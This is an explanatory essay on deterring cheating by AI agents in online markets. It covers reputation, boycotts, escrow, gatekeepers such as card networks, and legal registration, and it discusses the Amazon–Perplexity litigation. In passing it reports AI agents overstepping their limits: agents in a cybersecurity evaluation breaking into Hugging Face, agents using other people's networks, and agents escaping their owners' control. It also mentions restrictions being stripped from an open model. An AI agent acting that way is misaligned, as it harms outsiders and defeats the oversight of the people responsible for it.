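Harbord points out that merchants could not see how other merchants' agents behaved, and that changing agents was costly. Under those conditions, a merchant in Greif's model has no reason to dismiss an agent who has cheated him, so agents would always cheat. The boycott also works only if there are enough honest agents to replace the cheats, and trade collapses once too many agents have bad reputations.

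Harbord's solution comes from Greif's report that the traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. The compensation has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating, but smaller than the loss from permanent exclusion. In the data-cleaning market, that means between 50 and 90. Victims then have a reason to report cheating, and the market does not lose a useful provider after every mistake. But compensation also gives buyers a reason to make false accusations, so somebody has to check their claims.

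Historians disagree about whether the boycott existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows a boycott. They cite letters and court records in which Maghribi traders took disputes to Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and they report that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make debtors pay. In a later version of the paper, they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally. Greif defended his account in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. The dispute makes the Maghribis weak evidence that refusal can work without the backing of courts, though it does not affect the logic of the model.

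### A judge whose records traders have reason to check

In Greif's model, news of cheating reaches every merchant. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) consider what happens when traders must pay for that news. A trader who checks a stranger's record helps deter that stranger from cheating anybody, but bears the whole cost of the check. A victim who reports a cheat spends time and money to protect others. Traders will neither check nor report unless somebody makes it worthwhile for them.

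In their model, two strangers meet once and know nothing about each other's past. Each earns 1 if both are honest, and either can earn more by cheating. Without an institution, everybody cheats. Milgrom and colleagues add a judge, inspired by the private judges in medieval Europe who applied merchants' own commercial code, the "law merchant". Each dealing runs as follows.

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge to look up whether the other has failed to pay any past judgment. Both learn who has checked.
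2. If both have checked and neither has an unpaid judgment, they trade honestly. Otherwise they do not trade.
3. If one cheats, the victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having checked beforehand.
4. The judge awards compensation to a victim with a valid complaint. Nobody can force the cheat to pay it.
5. The judge records any unpaid award, and later traders who look it up refuse to deal.

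A trader who skips the check loses the right to complain. The other trader knows this and would cheat, so checking is in a trader's own interest.

The compensation has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and to repay the victim for complaining, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay it than lose all later trade. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, a cheat earns seven times as much as an honest trader. A check costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half the value of any compensation is lost in the transfer. With a discount factor of 0.9, traders still stay honest. Nobody cheats while the system works, so traders pay for checks but never for complaints.

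A marketplace for AI agents could copy this by guaranteeing refunds only to buyers whose software checked the provider's record before paying. An anonymous provider has no record to check, so purchases from it would carry no guarantee, and each buyer would have a self-interested reason to refuse to deal with it.

In the data-cleaning market, the provider has to expect to lose at least 50 if it cheats. If the provider pays a registration fee of q on every job, its later business is worth 9 × (10 − q), so it will pay compensation of 50 only if q is at most about 4.4. A buyer's check should be quick. Arbel and colleagues expect software to verify a credential against a public registry in milliseconds, whereas banks now spend days checking that a person may sign for a company.

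The system depends on an honest judge who can tell good work from bad. A dishonest judge could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation unless the trader paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, but they do not cover every form of extortion. Their model also leaves out competition between trading systems, so a cheat has no other market to go to.

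The history is again in dispute. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on the policies of the public authorities. Milgrom and colleagues do allow for a ruler in their model, suggesting that the local lord could appoint the judges and tax the trade those judges registered.

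### When silence looks bad

Buyers may not have to organise a boycott of anonymous agents if good providers identify themselves first. Several economists, including Milgrom, developed this argument around 1980. If buyers cannot tell providers apart, they treat each one as average, so the best providers gain by proving that they are better. The average among the silent providers then falls, and the next best gain by doing the same. This continues until only the worst stay silent, and buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

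The disclosure argument applies to facts that buyers can verify, such as a test result. A name proves less, because a cheat can have one too. Giving a name is a good sign only if cheats lose more by it than honest providers do, and that requires buyers to refuse to deal with known cheats. The argument can therefore extend a working boycott of known cheats to anonymous agents, but it cannot replace that boycott.

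Voluntary refusal can also fail to get started. If 20 of 1,000 anonymous providers would cheat, a buyer who picks one at random has a 2 percent chance of losing work worth 70, an average loss of 1.40. The buyer would pay up to 1.40 extra to an honest provider that could prove who it was. If proving its identity costs a provider 2 per job, no provider will do it.

Now suppose that 300 honest providers identify themselves anyway, perhaps because a large customer insists. The same 20 cheats are now among 700 anonymous providers, so a buyer who chooses one of the 700 loses 2 on average. From this point identification pays for itself, and each provider that identifies itself makes anonymity more costly for the rest. When only 100 remain anonymous, buyers will pay up to 14 more for an identified provider. The market can therefore settle with nobody or almost everybody identified, and no single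 provider can move it from one to the other.

With 30 cheats instead of 20, the average loss would start at 2.10, and honest providers would begin to identify themselves on their own. In this example, anonymity lasts only while cheating is rare, so buyers may not demand names until many of them have lost money.

Some honest parties also have good reasons not to identify themselves. Techdirt's *How To Bell The AI Cat?* proposes that AI systems should always prove they own a lasting identifier when somebody asks who they are, and that many online spaces should ban any that refuse. But it notes that people need pseudonyms and sometimes anonymity, and that it is often hard to tell whether one is dealing with a person or an AI. It therefore suggests that anyone who cannot or will not prove they are human should have to give an identifier.

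Cheats can hide among honest providers who stay anonymous. If 200 of the honest providers in the example never identify themselves, the anonymous group always contains at least 220 providers, and the average loss from hiring one of them is at most about 6.40. Buyers would still hire anonymous providers at 53 when identified ones charge 60, because 53 plus the average loss is less than 60. The 20 cheats could therefore go on collecting 53 a job.

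*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence, mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and finds that sellers often do not disclose their quality voluntarily. It also describes cases where an industry made disclosure easier. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee, which gave makers of good devices a way to stand out. Voluntary identification of AI agents seems more likely to spread if somebody first makes it easy and puts the results in a form buyers can compare.

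### How many buyers have to refuse

A boycott does not need every buyer. How many it needs depends on what the remaining buyers let a known cheat do.

In the data-cleaning market, an honest business is worth 100. A provider that cheats collects 60 at once, so cheating is unprofitable if everything it earns afterwards is worth no more than 40. If the buyers who still deal with it use escrow, it has to work honestly for them. Its later business would be worth 90 if nobody refused. When a share r of buyers refuse, cheating does not pay as long as

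60 + 90(1 − r) ≤ 100,

which means that at least 56 percent of buyers must refuse.

If the remaining buyers go on paying in advance, the provider can cheat every one of them. Its later business would then be worth 540 if nobody refused, and the condition becomes

60 + 540(1 − r) ≤ 100.

At least 93 percent of buyers must now refuse. This is the same as the share of later customers who had to know about the first fraud in the earlier calculation, because a cheat gains as much from a buyer who knows and pays anyway as from one who doesn't know.

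| Discount factor | Share that must refuse if the rest use escrow | Share that must refuse if the provider can cheat the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 84% |

Careful buyers therefore help a boycott work even if they don't refuse anyone themselves. A small boycott can deter a patient provider from cheating if the other buyers use escrow, but if they pay in advance, even a very patient provider will cheat unless more than five in six buyers join the boycott.

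The boycott can also grow on its own, for the reason Greif gave. Once more than about 44 percent of buyers refuse a known cheat, its remaining business is worth less than the 50 it would gain by cheating again, so other buyers who pay in advance have reason to refuse it too. Below 44 percent, they can safely hire it, provided they would all leave if it cheated again. Buyers can reason this way only if they know roughly how many others are refusing.

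These figures rest on several simplifications. Every act of cheating is discovered immediately, and the provider can't return under a new name, so the buyers who refuse must turn away anonymous agents as well as known cheaters. The price stays at 60. The provider meets one randomly chosen buyer per round and earns nothing that round if the buyer refuses.

The last assumption is the least realistic for software, which can send offers to many buyers at once. If a cheat can approach three buyers each round and needs only one to accept, the required shares rise from 56 to 82 percent and from 93 to 97 percent. With ten buyers a round, they rise to 94 and 99 percent. If the cheat can find out in advance which buyers never check records, it can approach only them, and the boycott has little effect until almost every buyer has joined.

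### Cheaper offers from anonymous sellers

Anonymous providers avoid the cost of proving who they are, so they can undercut identified ones. An honest anonymous provider with costs of 50 must charge at least that much. At a price of 50, the buyer gains 20 if the work is good, compared with a safe gain of 10 from an identified provider charging 60. The anonymous offer is better only if the chance of good work is above 86 percent. A price below 50 is a warning sign, because an honest provider would lose money on the job and, if anonymous, couldn't use it to build a reputation as an identified newcomer might.

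A buyer's agent that looks only for the lowest price ignores the risk of worthless work. Its owner can have it add the expected loss to each price before comparing offers. If worthless work would lose the buyer 70, an offer of 55 with a 10 percent risk of it is then equivalent to a safe offer of 62.

Discounts can also hurt buyers who never accept them, and the buyers who do accept them don't pay for the harm. By Shapiro's formula, identified providers need a price of at least 55.56 to have enough future profit to keep them honest. If anonymous competitors force the price down to 53, staying in business honestly is worth only 30, so even a provider with a perfect record gains more by taking one buyer's 53 and leaving.

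### Refusing for other people's benefit

A single buyer has almost no effect on whether a provider cheats. In a market of 1,000 buyers, one more buyer who refuses to deal with known cheats, even through escrow, lowers a cheat's expected later income by 0.09. The buyer gives up 10 each time it turns down a job that would have gone well. All buyers may be better off if most refuse, but each does better by letting the others refuse.

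A refund guarantee for buyers who check records does not solve this. It motivates buyers who fear losing their own money, and escrow already protects them.

Milgrom and colleagues also describe a simpler system without a judge, in which traders punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat. In their game, traders punish a cheat by cheating him, which is profitable in itself. Refusing a profitable sale gives up profit, so a boycott would have to rely on the threat of punishing traders who break it. Harbord leaves such threats out of his model as historically implausible, and cites a claim that nobody has found them in small-scale human societies.

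Software might make them more practical. On a public blockchain, anyone can see which accounts have paid a known cheat, and sellers could refuse those accounts. But the sellers would also give up profitable sales, and they would need to know whether a buyer had a good reason for paying the cheat.

Large buyers have more to gain from a boycott because they make up more of the market it protects. Dranove and Jin note that many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack the industry's credential. A boycott by one buyer with 30 percent of all purchases would lower a cheat's expected later income by 27, far more than a boycott by a small buyer could.

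### When both sides prefer anonymity

A boycott also deters cheating less if the agents it excludes can trade among themselves. In the data-cleaning market, a provider that cheats and then loses every identified buyer is still better off than an honest one if it can earn more than about 4.4 a job elsewhere. Suppose it does honest work for anonymous buyers at 55, with payment through escrow. It then earns 5 a job, worth 45 in total. Adding the 60 from the original cheat gives it 105, compared with 100 for an honest provider.

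Identified buyers already refuse every time, so they cannot prevent this by refusing more often. They could require a stake of more than 5 before giving a provider its first job. They could also pay more, so that a provider would lose more by leaving for the anonymous market.

Some customers prefer anonymous sellers because they have something to hide. Arbel and colleagues give the examples of a buyer of illegal goods, a money launderer, and a platform willing to host AI-generated material without asking where it came from. They cite Silk Road, an anonymous online market whose founder was convicted in the United States. Neither party to such a deal wants identification, so there is no market demand for it. The two may deal honestly with each other and still harm people outside the deal.

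### Harm to people who never chose to deal

Refusal protects people only when they can choose whether to deal with an agent. Arbel and colleagues mention a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, a neighbour whose property is damaged by an autonomous drone, and the victim of an AI-generated fake video. None of these people had a chance to check the agent's record.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face had not agreed to deal with these agents, so a policy of dealing only with reputable ones would not have protected it.

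Reputation can even reward an agent for harming outsiders. In the example from Arbel and colleagues, the householder whose agents used other people's networks had no reason to complain until the FBI arrived. If only customers could leave reviews, such agents would earn good ones, and other householders would hire them. A data-cleaning provider that did excellent work but secretly sold personal details from its customers' files could also earn good reviews and win more customers.

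A marketplace could reduce this problem by accepting complaints from outsiders who can prove harm. But it would first have to identify the agent responsible, and buyers would have to refuse an agent that had served them well. Refusing would leave each buyer worse off and benefit people it has never met.

### Whether voluntary adoption can be enough

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should eventually require AI agents to act in public only through algorithmic corporations, the registered companies they propose. They accept that many parties would demand registration even without a law. Lenders and buyers of services have to wait for the other side to perform, so they want someone they can hold liable if it doesn't. In high-stakes deals, they may refuse any party that looks too poor to pay for the damage it could cause.

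Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this demand will not be enough: some victims are not parties to the deal, some agents lie about who they are, some counterparties want anonymity, and others would rather not know who they are dealing with. They offer examples and legal precedents but do not estimate how common each problem is. The argument for self-sustaining refusal addresses some of these problems better than others.

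Lying is partly a technical problem, because a buyer that checks a signature against a registry can reject a forged credential without help from the law. But a rejected forger loses very little. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in a thousand times, an agent that takes $60 from each success takes in an average of six cents per attempt. Better checks would reduce the number of successes, and a penalty for presenting a false credential would make failures costly. A private marketplace can impose that penalty if it holds a deposit from the forger, but not if the forger has deposited nothing and the marketplace can't find its owner.

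The fourth reason, which Arbel and colleagues call "willful blindness", covers businesses that mean no harm but prefer not to check. Checking takes time and money, and it can drive away customers who do not want to identify themselves. A business that never asks can also say that it did not know. The model by Milgrom and colleagues includes a private remedy, in which a trader who does not check loses the right to compensation from the judge. A marketplace that gave refunds only to buyers who had checked would give even lazy buyers a good reason to do so.

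Developers could also build AI agents that check identities by default. Arbel and colleagues respond that not every developer would do so, and that users can remove such safeguards. They note that members of the public stripped most of the restrictions from a version of one of OpenAI's openly released models. This objection is strongest for people who want to avoid checks, since most ordinary buyers would have no reason to remove a check that protects their money.

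The private remedies therefore work best where the party that could refuse to deal is also the one that would bear the loss. For purchases such as data cleaning, a marketplace with reliable records, cheap checks and conditional refunds may not need a legal requirement, although providers may need encouragement before enough of them identify themselves. Many ten-cent purchases may not need identification, because the buyer can afford to lose the money.

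None of this solves the problem of strangers, or of customers who want anonymity. Both support Arbel and colleagues' claim that voluntary adoption will leave serious gaps, though they don't show that every public-facing agent needs to register. Willful blindness is also harder to prevent when someone else bears the loss. A firm that buys stolen customer data gets what it paid for, so the threat of losing a refund gives it no reason to ask who the seller is.

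## Requiring identification by law or through gatekeepers, and what that costs

A gatekeeper is a party that many transactions must pass through, such as a card network, marketplace or cloud provider. If a gatekeeper refuses to serve an agent, the agent loses every customer it would have reached through that gatekeeper, including those who never check records. A few such refusals can replace a boycott by buyers, each of whom is often better off leaving the boycotting to others.

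In the data-cleaning market, a boycott deters cheating if 56 percent of buyers join it and the rest use escrow. Suppose one payment network carries 60 percent of purchases and bars any provider that cheats. A provider that cheats then gets later business worth 36 instead of 90, so it makes 96 in total, compared with 100 from honest work. The network's decision has the same effect as a boycott by 600 of 1,000 buyers. If the remaining buyers pay in advance instead of using escrow, the networks that bar cheating providers must carry 93 percent of purchases, so several may have to act together.

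A gatekeeper also loses less than a buyer by refusing to deal with a known cheat. A buyer that turns down the cheat's escrowed offer gives up a gain of 10, but a network that bars the cheat still earns its fee if the customer hires another provider through it. The network loses the fee if the cheat persuades customers to pay some other way, which would also weaken the boycott.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can withhold | What it misses |
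|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Who pays whom, how much, and which payments customers dispute | Payment | Bad work that nobody disputes, and payments made another way |
| Marketplace | Offers, orders, complaints and sometimes the work itself | Listings, escrowed money and new orders | Deals made elsewhere |
| Website | An agent's requests, and whatever the agent discloses about itself | Access to pages and accounts | An agent that looks like a customer's ordinary browser |
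| Cloud provider | Who rents the computers and how heavily they use them | Computing power | What the agent promised its customers, and agents on their owners' machines |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring or that it orders them to produce | Money, property and permission to continue | Harm that nobody can trace, and owners or assets abroad |

A marketplace is usually best placed to judge conduct, because it receives the complaints and may be able to inspect the work. A payment network can enforce a ban more widely, but it needs someone else to report bad work. Cloud providers matter most for agents that have escaped their owners' control, since no agent can run without computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers that are registered companies, because a contract with one gives the seller legal protection.

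### What the card networks check

Mastercard announced in April 2025 that agents would have to register and pass verification before making payments through Agent Pay. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) describes Visa's version, which includes a "Know Your Agent" process that vets the AI companies Visa works with. Visa replaces the customer's card number with a token that only the authorised agent can use. It also checks each purchase against limits the customer has set, such as $100 for a pair of shoes. Visa counts 150 million merchant locations in its network, so an agent it refused would lose access to many shops.

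A shop also needs to know that a request really comes from an approved agent. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* and Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* describe how signed web requests make this possible:

1. The agent holds a private key. The shop has the matching public key, which can check the agent's signatures but can't produce them.
2. When the agent asks for a page or tries to pay, it signs the request. The signature covers the time, a session identifier, the shop's web address, and whether the agent is browsing or paying.
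3. The shop reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key.
4. If they match, the request came from somebody who holds an approved key, and nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.

A dishonest shop can't reuse the request at a second shop, because the web address would be wrong. The time and session identifier stop the shop from resending it later. But the signature would still be valid if an attacker had taken over the agent or its operator had switched to a worse model.

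Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* links the customer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). If the customer later disputes the purchase, everyone can check whether the agent followed its instructions. Mastercard says a newer service for payments between machines gives every agent a credential and enforces spending limits in software. The service covers cards and stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value.

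All these schemes mainly identify the buying agent. They protect shops from malicious bots and customers from agents that overspend. But in the data-cleaning market, the buyer pays first and the seller can cheat, so buyers would learn little from these schemes about whom to hire.

### Agent names and shared standards

The Agent Name Service comes closer to identifying sellers. It builds on the Domain Name System, which locates the server for a web address such as amazon.com. Sine (2026) writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that the service lets a business check who operates an agent, whether the software matches its registered version, and whether the owner or software has changed. GoDaddy, where Sine is an executive, helped develop the standard, which the Linux Foundation now hosts.

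In one of Sine's examples, a company uses an AI agent to choose suppliers. A supplier buys the agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it towards the supplier's own products. A record of ownership would warn the customer. Such a record partly addresses the problem of operators who sell a good name or replace the model behind it. The software check helps less when an operator rents a model that runs on somebody else's computers, because the model can change while the operator's own software stays the same.

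Several groups are trying to make such schemes work together. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International agreed in September 2026 to explore common principles for checking agents, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. The work covers payments in Singapore and runs through a platform that the country's central bank convened. Mastercard is also working with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets secure login standards. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season* describes their aim as a credential that shows everyone in a transaction that the shopper approved it.

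The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That June, PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) concluded that the infrastructure for checking agents' identity and authority did not yet exist at scale.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how to identify AI agents at its 127th meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two working groups, OAuth and WIMSE, examined whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Another session covered tracing actions through a chain of agents. Flanagan expects deciding when to use these tools, and what information to send through them, to be at least as hard as building them.

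### Permission to act and a record of conduct

Most of these schemes supply proof of authorisation, which shows that someone entitled to approve an agent's action did so. A reputation also needs a record of how the agent behaved in earlier dealings.

| Scheme | Who is behind the agent | What it may do | How it has behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's signed requests | An approved company | Browse or pay at a particular shop | No public record |
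| *Verifiable Intent* | The cardholder who authorised the agent | Follow the recorded instructions | Evidence about one purchase |
| Agent Name Service | The operator | What its owner has authorised | Changes of owner or software, but no customer complaints |
| ERC-8004 | Whoever holds the blockchain account | Whatever its file declares | Public feedback, much of it unreliable |

Suppose a buyer's agent pays 60 for data cleaning and can prove that its owner authorised the payment. The owner can't later deny approving it. But the proof doesn't show whether the provider cleaned the data, and it doesn't stop the buyer from falsely claiming that the work was bad.

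Checking an agent's authorisation also gives a shop only limited information about the agent. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request doesn't show that the request should be allowed, and that checking an agent's authority doesn't always require knowing whose authority it is using. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, a Visa executive describes "Know Your Agent" as linking an authenticated customer to the agent, its payment credential and the limits of its authority. A new agent with no track record could pass all these checks.

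Payment networks could turn some of this evidence into a record of conduct by counting how often an agent exceeded its instructions, or how often customers won disputes with a provider. Each entry would refer to a real payment, unlike nearly all the feedback in ERC-8004. Somebody would still have to judge the disputes, and a provider could add successful sales to its record by paying itself.

### A registry with legal duties on both sides

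Voluntary schemes leave out agents whose owners and customers both prefer anonymity, and they don't protect bystanders. Arbel and colleagues therefore want compulsory registration. Their registry of A-corps, the AI-run companies described earlier, would store the public keys of the agents that are allowed to act for each company. They compare it to the certificates that browsers check billions of times a day to confirm that a website is genuine.

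The registry could also publish the limits of each agent's authority. An entry might allow an agent to trade in one market and commit its company to at most $10,000 until a certain date. If the agent tried to sign a $50,000 contract, a check against the registry would fail. Under today's company law, a customer may instead have to find out what a firm's board privately told its representative.

The law would require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered and show their credentials, and would require businesses and platforms to check them. Arbel and colleagues compare these checks to the identity checks that banks, hotels and notaries already carry out. Penalties could include joint liability for businesses that fail to check, exclusion from the financial system for unregistered agents, and fines or criminal charges for presenting false credentials.

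Joint liability would give a firm that buys stolen data a reason to check who is selling it. Suppose one in 100 unregistered sellers offers stolen data and each such sale costs the victims 500, for an average harm of 5 per purchase. A firm that has to pay for this harm will spend 1 on a check. But if victims can trace only one sale in ten, the firm expects to pay 0.50 per purchase and will skip the check unless the penalty is more than twice the harm.

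Arbel and colleagues think states could extend their company registration systems to cover AI agents. They note that Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognising decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run largely through software on a blockchain. These laws make the legal form optional, so requiring agents to use one would go further.

### Amazon's suit over an undisclosed shopping agent

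A dispute between Amazon and the AI startup Perplexity shows how far existing US law lets a website insist that AI agents identify themselves. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. Comet did not send Amazon a label (a user-agent string) showing that an agent was at work.

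In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon says it "requires all AI agents to act transparently in the Amazon Store", according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered its agent's label.

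Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out during the case, but an appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on August 4, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Smith (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

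The court did not decide who is liable when an agent causes other kinds of harm, and it left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. MLex (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10.

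Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the evening of September 20. A popup told Muse users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can use stored details without seeing them. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, and accused the company of misleading the appeals court.

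If the contract claims succeed, websites will have a legal way to require disclosure, but they will still have to detect agents that ignore the requirement. Software sets its own user-agent string, so the string is easy to fake. A signed request is much harder to fake, but a missing signature proves little as long as most human customers don't send one either. A website could ask everyone without a signature to show a personhood credential, but this would burden every customer just to catch some agents.

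The case also shows why an honest agent might hide its identity. Amazon wanted the label so that it could block the Assistant, whatever its record. If agents that identify themselves are refused however they behave, well-behaved agents have as much reason to stay anonymous as cheats do, and anonymity is no longer a sign of a bad agent.

### The privacy of people behind agents

An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than their browsing history does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline, the payment company and the agent's developer may each need only part of this information. If they all see the same identifier, they or a data broker could put the parts together.

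One reply is to tell each party only what it needs to know, which Fourez calls "selective disclosure". A shop might learn that the customer approved a payment of up to $400 without seeing the rest of the instructions. Arbel and colleagues would let an agent's credential name its company but reveal the person behind the agent only to investigators, much as a bank discloses a cardholder's name only under legal process.

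Selective disclosure protects people from shops better than from whoever keeps the full record. *Verifiable Intent* links identity, instructions and purchases, so a leak or a broad legal demand could expose a great deal. Selective disclosure also doesn't prevent tracking if the agent shows the same identifier at every shop. Using a different identifier at each shop would prevent this, but then no shop could see how the agent had behaved elsewhere.

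Privacy and reputation conflict less than they seem to, because buyers and sellers need different information. A buyer who pays a data-cleaning provider in advance needs to know the provider's history, but the provider has little need to know the buyer's. A market can therefore give sellers lasting public names and let buyers use a new identifier for each purchase. If a buyer could also do serious damage, such as by not paying for a large order, the seller can first ask for a deposit rather than a name.

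### Small operators and powerful gatekeepers

A fixed registration cost burdens small operators most. If registration and checks cost $1,000 a year, a provider that sells 100,000 jobs a year pays one cent per job, while one that sells 100 jobs at a profit of $10 each loses its whole profit. Joint liability adds to the problem, because a cautious business may refuse any agent it doesn't recognise.

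A marketplace could reduce this burden by registering on behalf of its small sellers and limiting how much each can handle. Another way is to let developers sign up their own agents, as a Mastercard tool described by PYMNTS does. Visa's vetting covers its AI partners, which Lobo says include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but it is less clear how a hobbyist with a homemade agent would get approval.

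A gatekeeper may also use its position to protect its own business. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product skips much of what a shop wants customers to see. Amazon told reporters that third-party services should act openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

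Both arguments have some merit. Amazon has a strong claim to refuse agents that mishandle login details, since it may have to deal with the resulting fraud. Its claim is weaker against an agent that identifies itself and handles those details safely but competes with Amazon's own agent. The appeals court thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* recounts that civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

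A law could let large websites demand identification only if they publish their reasons for refusing agents and apply the same rules to their own agents. This would limit a shop's freedom to choose its partners, so it seems easier to justify for a dominant marketplace than for a small shop. Open standards also offer some protection. Sine warns that closed schemes would divide agents into private networks. Mastercard has published the specification for *Verifiable Intent* so that other payment networks can use it.

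Even well-meaning gatekeepers make mistakes, and these do more damage when gatekeepers share their decisions. If five gatekeepers each wrongly bar 1 percent of honest providers per round, and all honour one another's permanent bans, an honest data-cleaning business is worth about 69, compared with about 92 if only one gatekeeper makes such mistakes. Cheating once brings in 60, so honesty is still more profitable, but by a much smaller margin. Gatekeepers can share a standard for checking identity without automatically sharing bans, and a provider should be able to appeal before a ban spreads.

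### Evasion through other countries and open-weight models

An owner can register an agent in a country with lax rules. An owner can also use a private computer to run a model whose weights are public, and then neither a cloud provider nor the model's developer can require the agent to identify itself.

Rules that apply where an agent does business are harder to avoid. A foreign agent that wants to sell to American firms still has to get past their checks and needs a way to receive their money. It can take cryptocurrency directly, but a buyer legally required to check identities would break the law by paying an agent it hadn't identified.

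The law doesn't have to stop all such trade to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a data-cleaning provider that cheated and then worked for anonymous buyers made 105 in total, slightly more than an honest one. If a duty to check halves the number of anonymous buyers, the cheating provider's total falls to 82.5, which is less than the honest one makes.

Requiring identification works less well against agents that aren't trying to sell anything. An agent that breaks into computers doesn't need any customer's approval, and its owner may already have the money and hardware to run it. Registration would help investigators only if the attack led back to a registered company, and a careful attacker would avoid using one.

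### A five-dollar purchase and a 50,000-dollar contract

Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their mandate that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and driving, much as banks face stricter identity rules than coffee shops. A single buyer can also match checks to the stakes. Suppose 5 percent of anonymous sellers cheat, compared with 1 percent of sellers with a verified identity and a good record. If the buyer pays in advance, checking is worth up to 20 cents on a $5 purchase and up to $2,000 on a $50,000 contract.

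| | $5 data purchase | $50,000 data-cleaning contract |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's identity | A verified web name or payment address | A legal owner within reach of the buyer's courts |
| Authority | A spending limit on the buyer's agent | Signed proof that each agent may commit its owner to $50,000 |
| Record of conduct | A score, if looking it up costs almost nothing | Past jobs with verified payments, for the current model and prompt, and any proven fraud by the owner |
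| Payment | In advance, after an automatic check of a free sample | Ten stages of $5,000 through escrow |
| Access to the buyer's systems | None | Only the records needed, without names or contact details |
| What the seller learns about the buyer | That the payment is valid | The buyer's legal name |

A buyer making small purchases should also limit its total spending on unidentified sellers. A company whose agents make 2,000 purchases a day at $5 each spends $10,000, and one cheat using many names could collect much of it. A daily limit of $200 keeps the loss tolerable without requiring sellers to prove who they are.

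In the large contract, escrow protects the payment but not the customer records the provider will handle. Suppose a thief could sell the full records for $20,000, and the buyer has a 50 percent chance of discovering the theft. To deter it, the provider must stand to lose at least $40,000 if caught. If its reputation is worth $15,000, the buyer also needs a stake of $25,000. Removing names and contact details might reduce the value of the records to $2,000. The provider would then need only $4,000 to lose, so its reputation would be enough without a stake.

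A law could follow the same division by exempting the small purchase and requiring registration for the contract. The exemption would have to depend on total payments between the same parties, or a seller could avoid registration by splitting the contract into 10,000 purchases of $5. It would also have to depend on what the agent can access. A seller that charges $5 but asks for the password to a customer database should face the checks in the right-hand column.
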